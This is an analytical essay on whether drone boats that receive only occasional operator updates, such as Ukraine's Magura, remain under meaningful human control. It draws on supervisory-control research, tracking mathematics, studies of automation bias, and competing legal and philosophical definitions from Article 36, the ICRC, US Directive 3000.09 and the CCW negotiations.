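*Supervisory control* quotes Sheridan's strict definition of the term, in which one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" while the computer controls continuously. Only the instructions are intermittent in this definition, not the information people receive.

"Occasional updates" could mean *intermittent command*, where the human can send instructions only now and then, or *intermittent sight*, where the human receives pictures or data from the machine only now and then. Either can fail without the other because the signals travel in opposite directions. An operator with sight but no command might see the boat heading for a hospital ship and be unable to stop it. If the operator had command but no sight, they could still call off the attack, but nothing new from the boat would give them a reason to.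 The videos from Sevastopol and the *Ivan Khurs* are evidence of sight but not of command.

A gap in the commands is also hard to interpret. A pilot who watches an autopilot hold the right course for an hour has no reason to send anything, while a pilot whose link has been down for an hour cannot. A log of commands would have the same empty hour in both cases, although the first pilot could have stepped in at any moment. Sheridan's definition fits the first pilot, who is in the position that the Magura pilot described to CNN. The second pilot's boat is running on its last instructions. (Engineers also use "supervisory control" more loosely, for machines that somebody checks from time to time, so the term alone doesn't reveal how much the person sees.)

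In Sheridan's description of telerobotics, those last instructions may include constraints, plans and contingencies as well as goals. The single message "Go to this point, attack nothing, and turn back if you lose contact" settles what the boat should do for hours. But it covers only situations its sender thought of. The operators at Sevastopol in October 2022, for example, had not expected to meet the *Ivan Golubets*.

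An early experiment suggested that people can do a remote manipulation task with only brief glimpses of it. In McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966), a thesis that Sheridan supervised, three people used a pair of mechanical fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and fit it into a hole. They did this ten times under each of 18 conditions. In half of the conditions they could see the screen throughout, and in the other half they saw it for only 0.6 seconds every 4.3 seconds. With a light block and no delay, seeing only glimpses raised the average time from 61 to 80 seconds, but the number of commands hardly changed (19.1 and 19.8). During the dark periods, the subjects extrapolated from what they had last seen. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity channel for pictures might be enough, or that several operators could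 take turns using one.

This is weak evidence about operations at sea. One of the three subjects was McCandlish, who intensely disliked the glimpses and did worse with them. The gaps lasted less than four seconds, and nothing on the screen moved unless the subject had set it moving.

McCandlish also gave two subjects automatic routines for picking up the block, finding the hole and letting go. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, one subject's commands fell from over 30 to about 20 and the other's from 24 to 16. The number of errors did not change significantly, and the second subject took longer than before. Both found the task much easier, although McCandlish saw some signs that the routines had made them careless.

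### How long an operator can look away

Robotics researchers later looked for a way to measure how much attention a machine needs. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this as the time for which a person can be expected to ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is how long the person must then spend on the robot to bring it back to its best. The two give an estimate, called *fan-out*, of how many identical robots one person can run:

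fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a boat can go nine minutes without attention and then needs three minutes of it. The fan-out is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 boats. After attending to the first boat, the operator spends three minutes on each of the other three and returns nine minutes later, just as the first needs attention again.

Crandall and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, partly because people need time to work out what a robot has been doing while they were away. If that adds half a minute per boat, the formula gives about 3.6, so the operator can run only three. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can really manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the operator can handle in practice, and the two most common older models both overestimated this number.

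Neglect time also shrinks as the robot's surroundings become more complicated, and it is close to zero for a robot that a person steers directly. A boat on the open sea may need no input for an hour. When the same boat is under fire near a warship, ten seconds may be too long for its operator to look away. If the neglect time is ten seconds and the boat then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 1.08, which means one operator for one boat.

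The formula assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, so the operator can deal with them one after another. Boats that attack together break this assumption because they all reach the terminal phase, the most demanding part, at the same time. Someone who ran four boats comfortably during the crossing would then have four terminal phases to handle at once. This is consistent with Georgetown Security Studies Review's description of several people operating a swarm together.

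Neglect time also depends on the threshold someone chooses for acceptable performance. A good autopilot gives a neglect time of hours if the boat only has to stay on course. But if acceptable performance means not heading for the wrong ship, the neglect time may run out as soon as a second vessel comes near, even though the boat is steering perfectly.

### What can change in ten minutes

At its cruising speed of 22 knots, a Magura covers about 6.8 kilometres in a ten-minute gap. Its movement is easy to predict because the course is stored in its computer, but the target ship's movement is less predictable. At 15 knots, the ship can move 4.6 kilometres in any direction in the same ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 67 square kilometres. If it sails straight towards the boat, the two close by more than 11 kilometres, and a ship that was barely visible in the last picture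 may be alongside in the next.

Shorter gaps reduce the area disproportionately, because it grows with the square of the time. After one minute the same ship could have moved only 460 metres, so the circle would cover about two-thirds of a square kilometre, a hundredth of the earlier area.

After a long gap, the ship has to be found again. If the picture has come back, the operator can do it. If it hasn't, either the boat's computer has to pick out the right ship from whatever is in those 67 square kilometres, or the boat has to give up. The gap begins as a navigation problem, but if the computer picks out the ship, the machine is selecting the target.

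A moored ship or a bridge doesn't move, so the boat can reach it using an old position. But the operator's information about the target can still go out of date, because in ten minutes a tug may come alongside the ship or a train may start across the bridge.

### How much data an estimate needs

Control engineers have studied the related problem of how often data must arrive for a computer to keep track of something. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out what happens when some measurements never arrive.

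The one-dimensional case needs only a little algebra. Suppose that without new data, the error in the estimate grows by a factor *a* at every step, where *a* is greater than 1. The squared error then grows by *a*². Let *p* be the probability that a measurement arrives at any given step. If one arrives, it cuts the error back to a size that depends mainly on the quality of the sensor, however large the error was before. If none arrives, which has probability 1 − *p*, the old squared error is *a*² times as large. On average, then, each step multiplies the old squared error by (1 − *p*)*a*². Old errors fade away if this number is below 1 and pile up without limit if it isn't. The average squared error therefore stays bounded only if

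*p* > 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.2 the threshold is about 0.31. If 40% of the measurements arrive, each step multiplies the old squared error by 0.86 on average, and the average squared error stays bounded. If only 25% arrive, the factor is 1.08, and the average grows forever. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of magnitude 1.25, for which the threshold is 0.36. The error stayed bounded at an arrival probability of 0.4 and grew dramatically at 0.3. For systems with several linked quantities, they could generally give only bounds on the threshold, but Mo and Sinopoli later computed it for most such systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

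So a computer can keep a usable estimate while losing more than half of its data, and intermittent contact doesn't have to mean losing track of things. But even as an engineering result, this is weaker than it may sound.

A bounded error can still be several kilometres, because "bounded" only means that the average doesn't grow forever. The threshold also depends on whether one averages the error or its square, as *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out. By the same reasoning as above, the threshold for the error itself is 1 − 1/*a*, or about 0.17 for *a* = 1.2. With 25% of the data arriving, the average size of the error would stay bounded, but the average of its square would not.

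A ship also differs greatly from the system in the example. Its speed limits how far it can get from its last known position, so the uncertainty grows by addition rather than multiplication. In the formula this corresponds roughly to *a* = 1, where the threshold is zero and any steady flow of data, however small, is enough in the long run, but an attack is too short for a long-run result to apply. The theorem also assumes that each measurement is lost independently of the others, whereas jamming tends to cause one long gap, often close to the target.

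A more basic limitation for human control is that the mathematics does not include a person. A boat with excellent sensors could track a ship to within a metre without anyone on shore knowing. A small error indicates where the ship is, but not whether it is a warship, who is on board, or whether anyone could still call off the attack. The moral and legal tests of control largely concern those questions.

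### Taking over after a gap

A Kalman filter makes the best possible use of each measurement as soon as it arrives, but a person who looks back at a screen first has to work out what is going on. Psychologists call this *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch simulated self-driving cars and drones. After about ten uneventful seconds, up to three vehicles converged on the one they were watching, from any of eight positions around the car or fourteen around the drone. The participants only had to observe and report. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where threats could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated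 on the side of the danger improved their awareness without adding to the workload, even with the screens switched off.

A surface boat is more like the car in this respect. The vest result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how information reaches people, which designers can improve. But the participants rated themselves, and their ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Someone who was missing information might not have realized it and so might not have given a lower rating.

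Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to a boat pilot's in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Their 32 participants, some navigators and some gamers, supervised simulated autonomous vessels and had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, but the second time the participants had to notice the problem themselves. The experiment varied how long they had been watching (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), how much time they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had software to support their decisions.

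Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without the software. Navigators did no better overall than gamers. The longer wait bored people but made only a small difference to their performance. That is mildly reassuring about long crossings, but the wait lasted half an hour and a Magura might need 20 hours. The time limits are more worrying. At top speed, a Magura travels about 430 metres in 20 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in 60. A pilot who regained the picture half a kilometre from a ship would have little more than the 20 seconds allowed in the harder condition, and would have to identify the ship as well as steer the boat.

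The participants in that experiment had been watching before they had to act. After a break in the link, an operator has only the machine's reports and a memory of the last picture. If the machine also suggests an answer, the operator may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated drone strikes. In the first of two experiments, 135 people each completed 12 trials. In each trial they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's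 opinions were random, and it had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

On their own, people were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. People who changed their answer had been less sure of it to begin with (49 on a scale of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs).

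The researchers did not mean the task to resemble real military targeting, and the robot was built to seem lifelike. A trained officer who has studied photographs of Russian warships may well be harder to sway. The result is also less relevant to the strikes of 2022 and 2023 than to newer boats, whose software helps find targets. On such a boat, a person could approve every strike and still add little to the software's choice of target.

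## What the definitions of meaningful human control require

Few people would call it control when a person "in the loop" approves every strike but adds nothing to the choice of target. Since 2013, lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have proposed many tests that would exclude such cases, but no definition is generally accepted, as Braga de Sousa (2025) notes in *Unpacking the Notion of “Meaningful Human Control”*.

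For a weapon with an unreliable link, the most important difference between the tests is when they require human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the UN talks, lists questions that the chair of the CCW's expert group put to states, including whether the law always requires human control or oversight while a weapon selects and strikes its target, and whether people can sometimes exercise it earlier, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If control can be complete at launch, a weapon may lose contact for the rest of its journey and still count as controlled. But losing contact for even the last few seconds could fail a test that requires somebody to be able to stop the weapon until impact.

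### The responsibility gap

Several of the definitions grew out of a worry about blame. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets destroys a bus full of civilians. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, which a court could look for in a soldier who picked the bus but not in a machine. The commander may honestly say that nobody could have predicted the mistake. So may the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who approved the weapon, who each played a small part, perhaps years earlier. If all these defences are sound, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. Philosophers call this the *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

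Some philosophers think the gap is avoidable. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where it can recognise lawful targets, and would be to blame for using it anywhere else. This works as long as the commander can judge the conditions. In Johannes Himmelreich's account of control, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. To judge the conditions, the commander therefore needs to know that the weapon's situation is similar to the one they had in mind, which is hard to know an hour after the last picture from a busy area.

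The gap concerns individuals more than states. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for harm by autonomous weapons because there may be no individual who had the necessary intent. But compensation from a state serves a different purpose from punishing a person who committed a crime. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), insists that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

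### Control over each attack

Article 36, the group that brought the phrase into use, made its demand more specific in a second paper in 2013, which listed three requirements. People planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

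A person could meet all three at the moment of launch. In 2016 Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes went further, asking for timely human judgement and action together with "a potential for timely intervention". They also wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Under this wording, nobody has to watch continuously, but somebody has to be able to step in while it would still make a difference.

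How much human input meaningful human control requires depends on what counts as one attack. A weapon might be allowed to search a whole region for nine hours and strike whatever it finds. If all of that is a single attack, one decision at the start covers it, but if each target is a separate attack, that decision doesn't properly cover any of them. Supporters of human control therefore want to limit the time and area that one decision can cover.

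A draft text from July 2024 included weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" among autonomous weapons. Under that wording, an occasional message from an operator would not be enough to take a weapon out of the category. Article 36 (2024) supported the wording as a safeguard against loopholes.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a less demanding definition in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure they are acting lawfully. It also requires proper design, testing and training to give operators effective control over the weapon's use.

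Horowitz and Scharre started from how people use existing weapons, many of which cannot be called back after launch, so their definition does not require an abort button. This is an advantage, since a definition that put most artillery beyond human control would do little to identify the new problem. The definition is weaker where it asks for "enough" information without limiting how old that information can be. Information that is enough at launch can be badly out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

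### Levels of control

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, divides human supervision of weapons into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
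5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts level 1, and level 2 if the person has the time and information to choose properly. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias. Level 4 makes that bias worse, because the attack proceeds if the person does nothing.

His conditions for level 1 are stricter about timing than those of any other definition. When starting an attack, the person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to notice and react to any changes since the planning. They must think actively about the target and have time to do so. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

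Taken literally, the last condition excludes an ordinary artillery shell. A defender of Sharkey could reply that a shell is in the air only briefly, flies to a particular point and cannot redirect itself. This seems right, but it changes the test, because how much being unable to abort matters would then depend on how long the weapon is beyond the operator's control and what it can do in that time.

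The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini build something like this into a graded model. They keep Sharkey's levels with small changes but argue that no single level suits every weapon and situation. In their view, human control should allow people to catch the weapon's mistakes before they harm civilians, ensure that a court can hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

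Rules of the form "if this weapon in these conditions, then this level of control" would put those aims into practice. The "if" part covers the mission (defensive or offensive, against people or equipment), the place (above all, whether civilians may be there) and how the weapon works (for example, whether it loiters or learns). For example, a rule could allow level 4 for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles in a well-ordered setting, because the human veto may be enough there.

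Levels 1 and 2 would apply by default, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 3 could be acceptable for a target chosen during planning if an operator confirms shortly before the attack that nothing relevant has changed. In places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, it could also be acceptable against targets with people in them. Level 5 would count as a lack of control unless the limits on time and space were tight enough that the choice of targets could still be reliably attributed to a person.

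Amoroso and Tamburrini classify a fire-and-forget missile that locks on to a tank its operator has selected as level 1, although the operator can do nothing after firing. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile when it searches a marked-out box for targets. The operator believes that there are valid targets in the box but doesn't choose among them. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let people select targets by laser, because the original did not fit its rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

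Under their model, a complete loss of contact can therefore be acceptable after a person has chosen a particular target, but hardly any loss is acceptable before that. The drawback is that states would need to negotiate many rules, and weapons change faster than treaties can be revised.

### Tracking and tracing

In their 2018 philosophical account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead ask what relation a person must have to a system to be responsible for what it does. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and organisations, and arrive at two conditions.

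*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against an ammunition depot but would call off the attack if refugees were sheltering there. The weapon tracks that reason if it can detect the refugees and turn away, but not if it strikes regardless, even if it hits exactly the building the commander named.

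*Tracing* means that the outcome can be properly linked to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, and must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who signs a form without knowing how the weapon behaves does not meet this condition.

Neither condition specifies when someone has to act. Philosophers usually illustrate tracing with drunk driving. The driver may have been unable to brake in time, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Responsibility for a weapon's strike can likewise go back to the person who sent it. Liu and Xu write that this kind of control can exist without direct and constant operation by a human.

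So a gap in contact is acceptable as long as the weapon keeps responding to the right reasons throughout it. This may be a demanding standard, since the weapon would have to recognise refugees, a surrender or a hospital without help, or its users would have to send it only where such things cannot arise. A perfect connection doesn't guarantee control either, because an operator with a live picture who doesn't understand why the software has marked a building could fail the tracing condition.

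The conditions are difficult to apply. People in the same chain of command may have different reasons, and someone has to decide which are relevant. It is also unclear how well a system must respond to those reasons. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a theory engineers can put directly into practice.

### Control over the whole targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that this debate pays too much attention to the person who fires the weapon. In NATO's targeting process, commanders set objectives, analysts develop and check targets, and specialists choose weapons and estimate civilian harm. Commanders then assign forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and others assess the result. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. If control meant seeing and choosing the target at the moment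 of release, the pilot would have very little, although the organisation as a whole might have a great deal.

Under this view, people can exercise most of the control before launch, and losing the link to a weapon is not necessarily serious if they have already decided what it will hit. The Dutch government has taken a similar position, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack.

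Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this suits planned attacks on known targets much better than attacks on targets that appear during a mission. Nobody can check an unforeseen target in advance. Spreading control among many people also risks reopening the responsibility gap, because thirty people may each do a small part competently without any of them understanding the whole. Ekelhof describes real military practice better than operator-centred definitions do, but the tracing condition would still require at least one person in the process who knew enough to answer for the outcome.

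### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes the most detailed limits among the official positions. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons used against people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. It also wanted to keep these weapons away from civilians and to require effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

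Restricting an attack to one hour and ten square kilometres before launch reduces how much can change without anyone noticing. Supervision during the attack allows people to respond to changes that still occur. A short interruption in supervision would be compatible with these limits, but not if it lasted through the only period in which intervention could help.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why it would limit autonomous weapons to striking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but not after they get off. A weapon still relying on the earlier information would then hit civilians. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so old information about it is less dangerous. The limit doesn't remove every danger, since even a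 tank may have a wounded or surrendering crew, or civilians beside it.

### The American directive

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and situation, and that exercising judgement does not require manual control. For example, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to switch on a defensive system that then fires by itself.

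The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most commonly cited definition. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These weapons include homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if people use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected targets.

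Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while semi-autonomous ones generally do not. To be exempt, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets when communications fail, though it may continue towards a target that an authorised person selected earlier.

The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further instructions. This is the closest any official wording comes to a rule for intermittent contact. The weapon may finish an engagement that a person started, but losing the link must not give it more autonomy in choosing targets. It is less clear whether this amounts to *meaningful* control, because a person can select a target using poor or old information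 and still satisfy the definition.

### The text from the UN talks

The CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of negotiation. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

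Before adoption, the chair put an interpretation on record, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations. Under that interpretation, whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people responsible for an attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. Giving the weapon a category, such as "tanks", and letting it select which ones to hit does not put it outside the description.

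The chair presented the report the following week and said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), detailed what this could involve, using the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and ensure that people can anticipate and control their effects. They could do this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission by itself.

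The draft's most important provision for a weapon that loses contact was that states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a timer could replace a human with a working link. A timer would eventually end the danger, but it couldn't stop the weapon early if a bus came into its path.

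The wording changed considerably over the following months. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the December draft for not making clear that systems without human control should be banned, and for dropping a demand for predictable and explainable effects. By July, according to the ICRC, a similar demand was back, but the restriction to military objectives by nature was gone. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair revised the paragraphs on human control again in the last week. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The December draft is therefore better evidence of what states discussed than of what they accepted.

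Governments also read the result differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide on its form. Article 36 (2025), commenting on an earlier draft, considered it essential that human control extend to a weapon's "use and effects". That phrase would make it harder to argue that control ends at launch, though it doesn't require the communications link to stay open.

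### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. As machines become more capable, they say, people should act more like commanders directing subordinates.

Their model is *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's philosophy of command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the constraints, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The commander's intent guides them when they receive no further orders. It suits broken communications well because armies developed it for people whom their commanders could not always reach.

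But mission command relies on trust, shared understanding and a duty to use initiative responsibly. A lieutenant who loses radio contact can recognise that the original order no longer makes sense, whereas a machine may follow its constraints without understanding their purpose. A court can also punish a lieutenant who commits a crime, but it cannot punish a machine. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do and answer "Yes and No" for several of the principles. Until machines can meet those principles, calling the relationship "command" describes how people would like to use them and does not close the responsibility gap.

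### Turning control into a number

Nayak and colleagues try to make control measurable. They designed their score for cyber weapons, but its five parts could apply to other weapons too. Each receives a mark from 0 to 1:

- *Understand* (weight 0.25): how well the state has examined the weapon's behaviour beforehand
- *Predict* (0.25): whether it can list the possible targets in advance
- *Override* (0.30): whether someone can abort the attack
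- *Time* (0.10): how long people have between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible
- *Audit* (0.10): whether an outside body can review records of what happened

The total is the weighted sum. Nayak and colleagues say the weights are illustrative and not derived from data. The *Override* score is 1 if an abort channel is always available, 0.5 if it may be unavailable during the operation, and 0 if there is none. A weapon with full marks for everything else would therefore have a total of 1.00, 0.85 or 0.70. The cyber attack Stuxnet scores 0.44.

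The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.7 × *π* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15, which no court has adopted. If *π* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, so the weapon with the unreliable abort channel fails. If *π* is only 0.1, the pass mark drops to 0.35, and even a weapon that nobody can stop passes easily.

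Nayak and colleagues recognise that a good total can hide a bad part, and also require a separate check of each part. For *Override*, the minimum is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, whatever the target, so the weapon with the unreliable channel fails even against an obviously military target. The total and the separate check can therefore give opposite results for the same weapon, and the separate check depends entirely on a number that the researchers chose.

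The score also fails to distinguish between kinds of unreliable link. A channel that drops out for an hour during a long approach and one that drops out just before impact both get 0.5. The score is useful for making assumptions visible, but the weights and thresholds determine the result, and people who disagree about control will disagree about those.

### Which definitions can accept gaps

Most of these definitions do not address intermittent links directly, so many of the conditions in the table are inferences from their wording.

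| Definition | When people must exercise control | Can it accept a gap in contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, with Roff and Moyes | At the start of each attack, with a chance to intervene later | Yes, if contact returns while intervention can still help |
| Horowitz and Scharre | When deciding to use the weapon | Yes, if the information behind the decision is still good enough at impact |
| Sharkey | From deliberation until the attack can no longer be stopped | Only if the gap is too short to hide a change or delay an abort |
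| Amoroso and Tamburrini | By default, when choosing each target | Yes, after a person has chosen the particular target; before that, only within very tight limits |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At no fixed time | Yes, if the weapon keeps responding to the relevant reasons and a person who understood it is responsible |
| Ekelhof | Throughout planning and execution | Yes, if the earlier steps settled the target and those facts still hold |
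| ICRC | Before launch through limits, then through supervision | Yes, if the limits hold and people can still intervene in time |
| Directive 3000.09, for semi-autonomous weapons | When selecting the target or specific group | Yes, if the weapon selects nothing new while out of contact |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Before launch through limits, with a way to end the mission | Yes, if people can anticipate the effects and the weapon can stop itself |
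| Hepworth and colleagues | When setting the purpose and constraints | Yes, if the machine can follow them reliably without further orders |
| Nayak and colleagues | Before, during and after the attack | The total can allow it, but the separate check on aborting requires an almost continuous channel |

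## Whether intermittent input counts as control

The claim about the Ukrainian boats takes it for granted that people who contact a weapon only now and then do not control it. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Between updates, the boat performed functions that matter morally.
2. During those gaps, no human could notice a change or stop the attack.
3. Human control is meaningful only if a human can do both until impact.
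4. So the boat was not under meaningful human control.

The demand for control until impact is close to Sharkey's conditions for his highest level of control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2014), a group of researchers he chaired, told a CCW meeting that similar conditions were the minimum for meaningful control.

"Until impact" is ambiguous, though. If it means that a human must be able to notice a problem and stop the attack at every moment from launch, one lost connection in the middle of the Black Sea ends control. That seems too strict, because a pilot who loses the picture for an hour in open water and then gets it back has lost nothing the attack depends on. It is more reasonable to require that ability only at the end. But then the argument works only against a boat that was out of contact at the end, and "occasional updates" doesn't establish that.

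### Steering and choosing a target

On a long crossing, a boat mostly steers between updates. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines meaningful human control as control over the critical functions, and steering is not one of them.

Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?* shows how easily autonomous navigation gets confused with autonomous decisions to kill. It calls the Maguras autonomous, then explains that designers of such vessels have mostly left the decision to kill to a remote operator. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says in the article that he has no problem with remote-controlled weapons but worries about a machine making life-or-death decisions. A person can share that worry without objecting to an autopilot.

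Still, steering carries more risk when the boat is itself the weapon. Hybrid CoE's *Uncrewed maritime vessels* (2024) points out that the sea surface is full of other vessels and fixed structures that a boat has to avoid. A cargo ship on autopilot can also kill someone in a collision, but it doesn't carry explosives meant to go off when it hits something. If the drone boat's charge is live in transit and a fishing boat crosses its course, a navigation error becomes an attack on a target that nobody chose. So the objection about steering holds as long as the boat can't strike anything on its own between updates, which depends on both its design and where it travels.

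### Contact at the decisive moment

The share of the journey that a person spends in contact with the drone is a poor measure of control, and so is the number of messages. Someone who is in contact for only the last half-hour of a 20-hour trip may still make every decision that matters.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control leaves more time to think, while real-time control lets people use all the available information about the situation, provided it reaches them. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible early and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. A silent crossing followed by a live final approach fits that recommendation well. If an attack went that way, the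 premise that nobody could notice or intervene is false for the final approach, which is the part that matters.

A working link does not prove human control. Article 36 warns in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* that a person may be "in", "on" or "touching" the loop without having adequate control. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person has fired it every time but has controlled almost nothing. American diplomats have made a similar point at the UN, saying that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's suggestions exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). To have control, the person at the decisive moment needs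 a picture good enough to judge by, time to look at it, and the freedom to refuse.

### Torpedoes and fire-and-forget missiles

Horowitz and Scharre make the main objection to requiring control until impact. Commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a stone can't be recalled once it leaves a sling. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then guides the missile. Naval commanders launch missiles and torpedoes in much the same way, so requiring control until impact would mean that navies have fought without meaningful control for well over a century. Horowitz and Scharre count all of these attacks as controlled, including those with fire-and-forget weapons, because trained people know how the weapon will behave and what its limits are.

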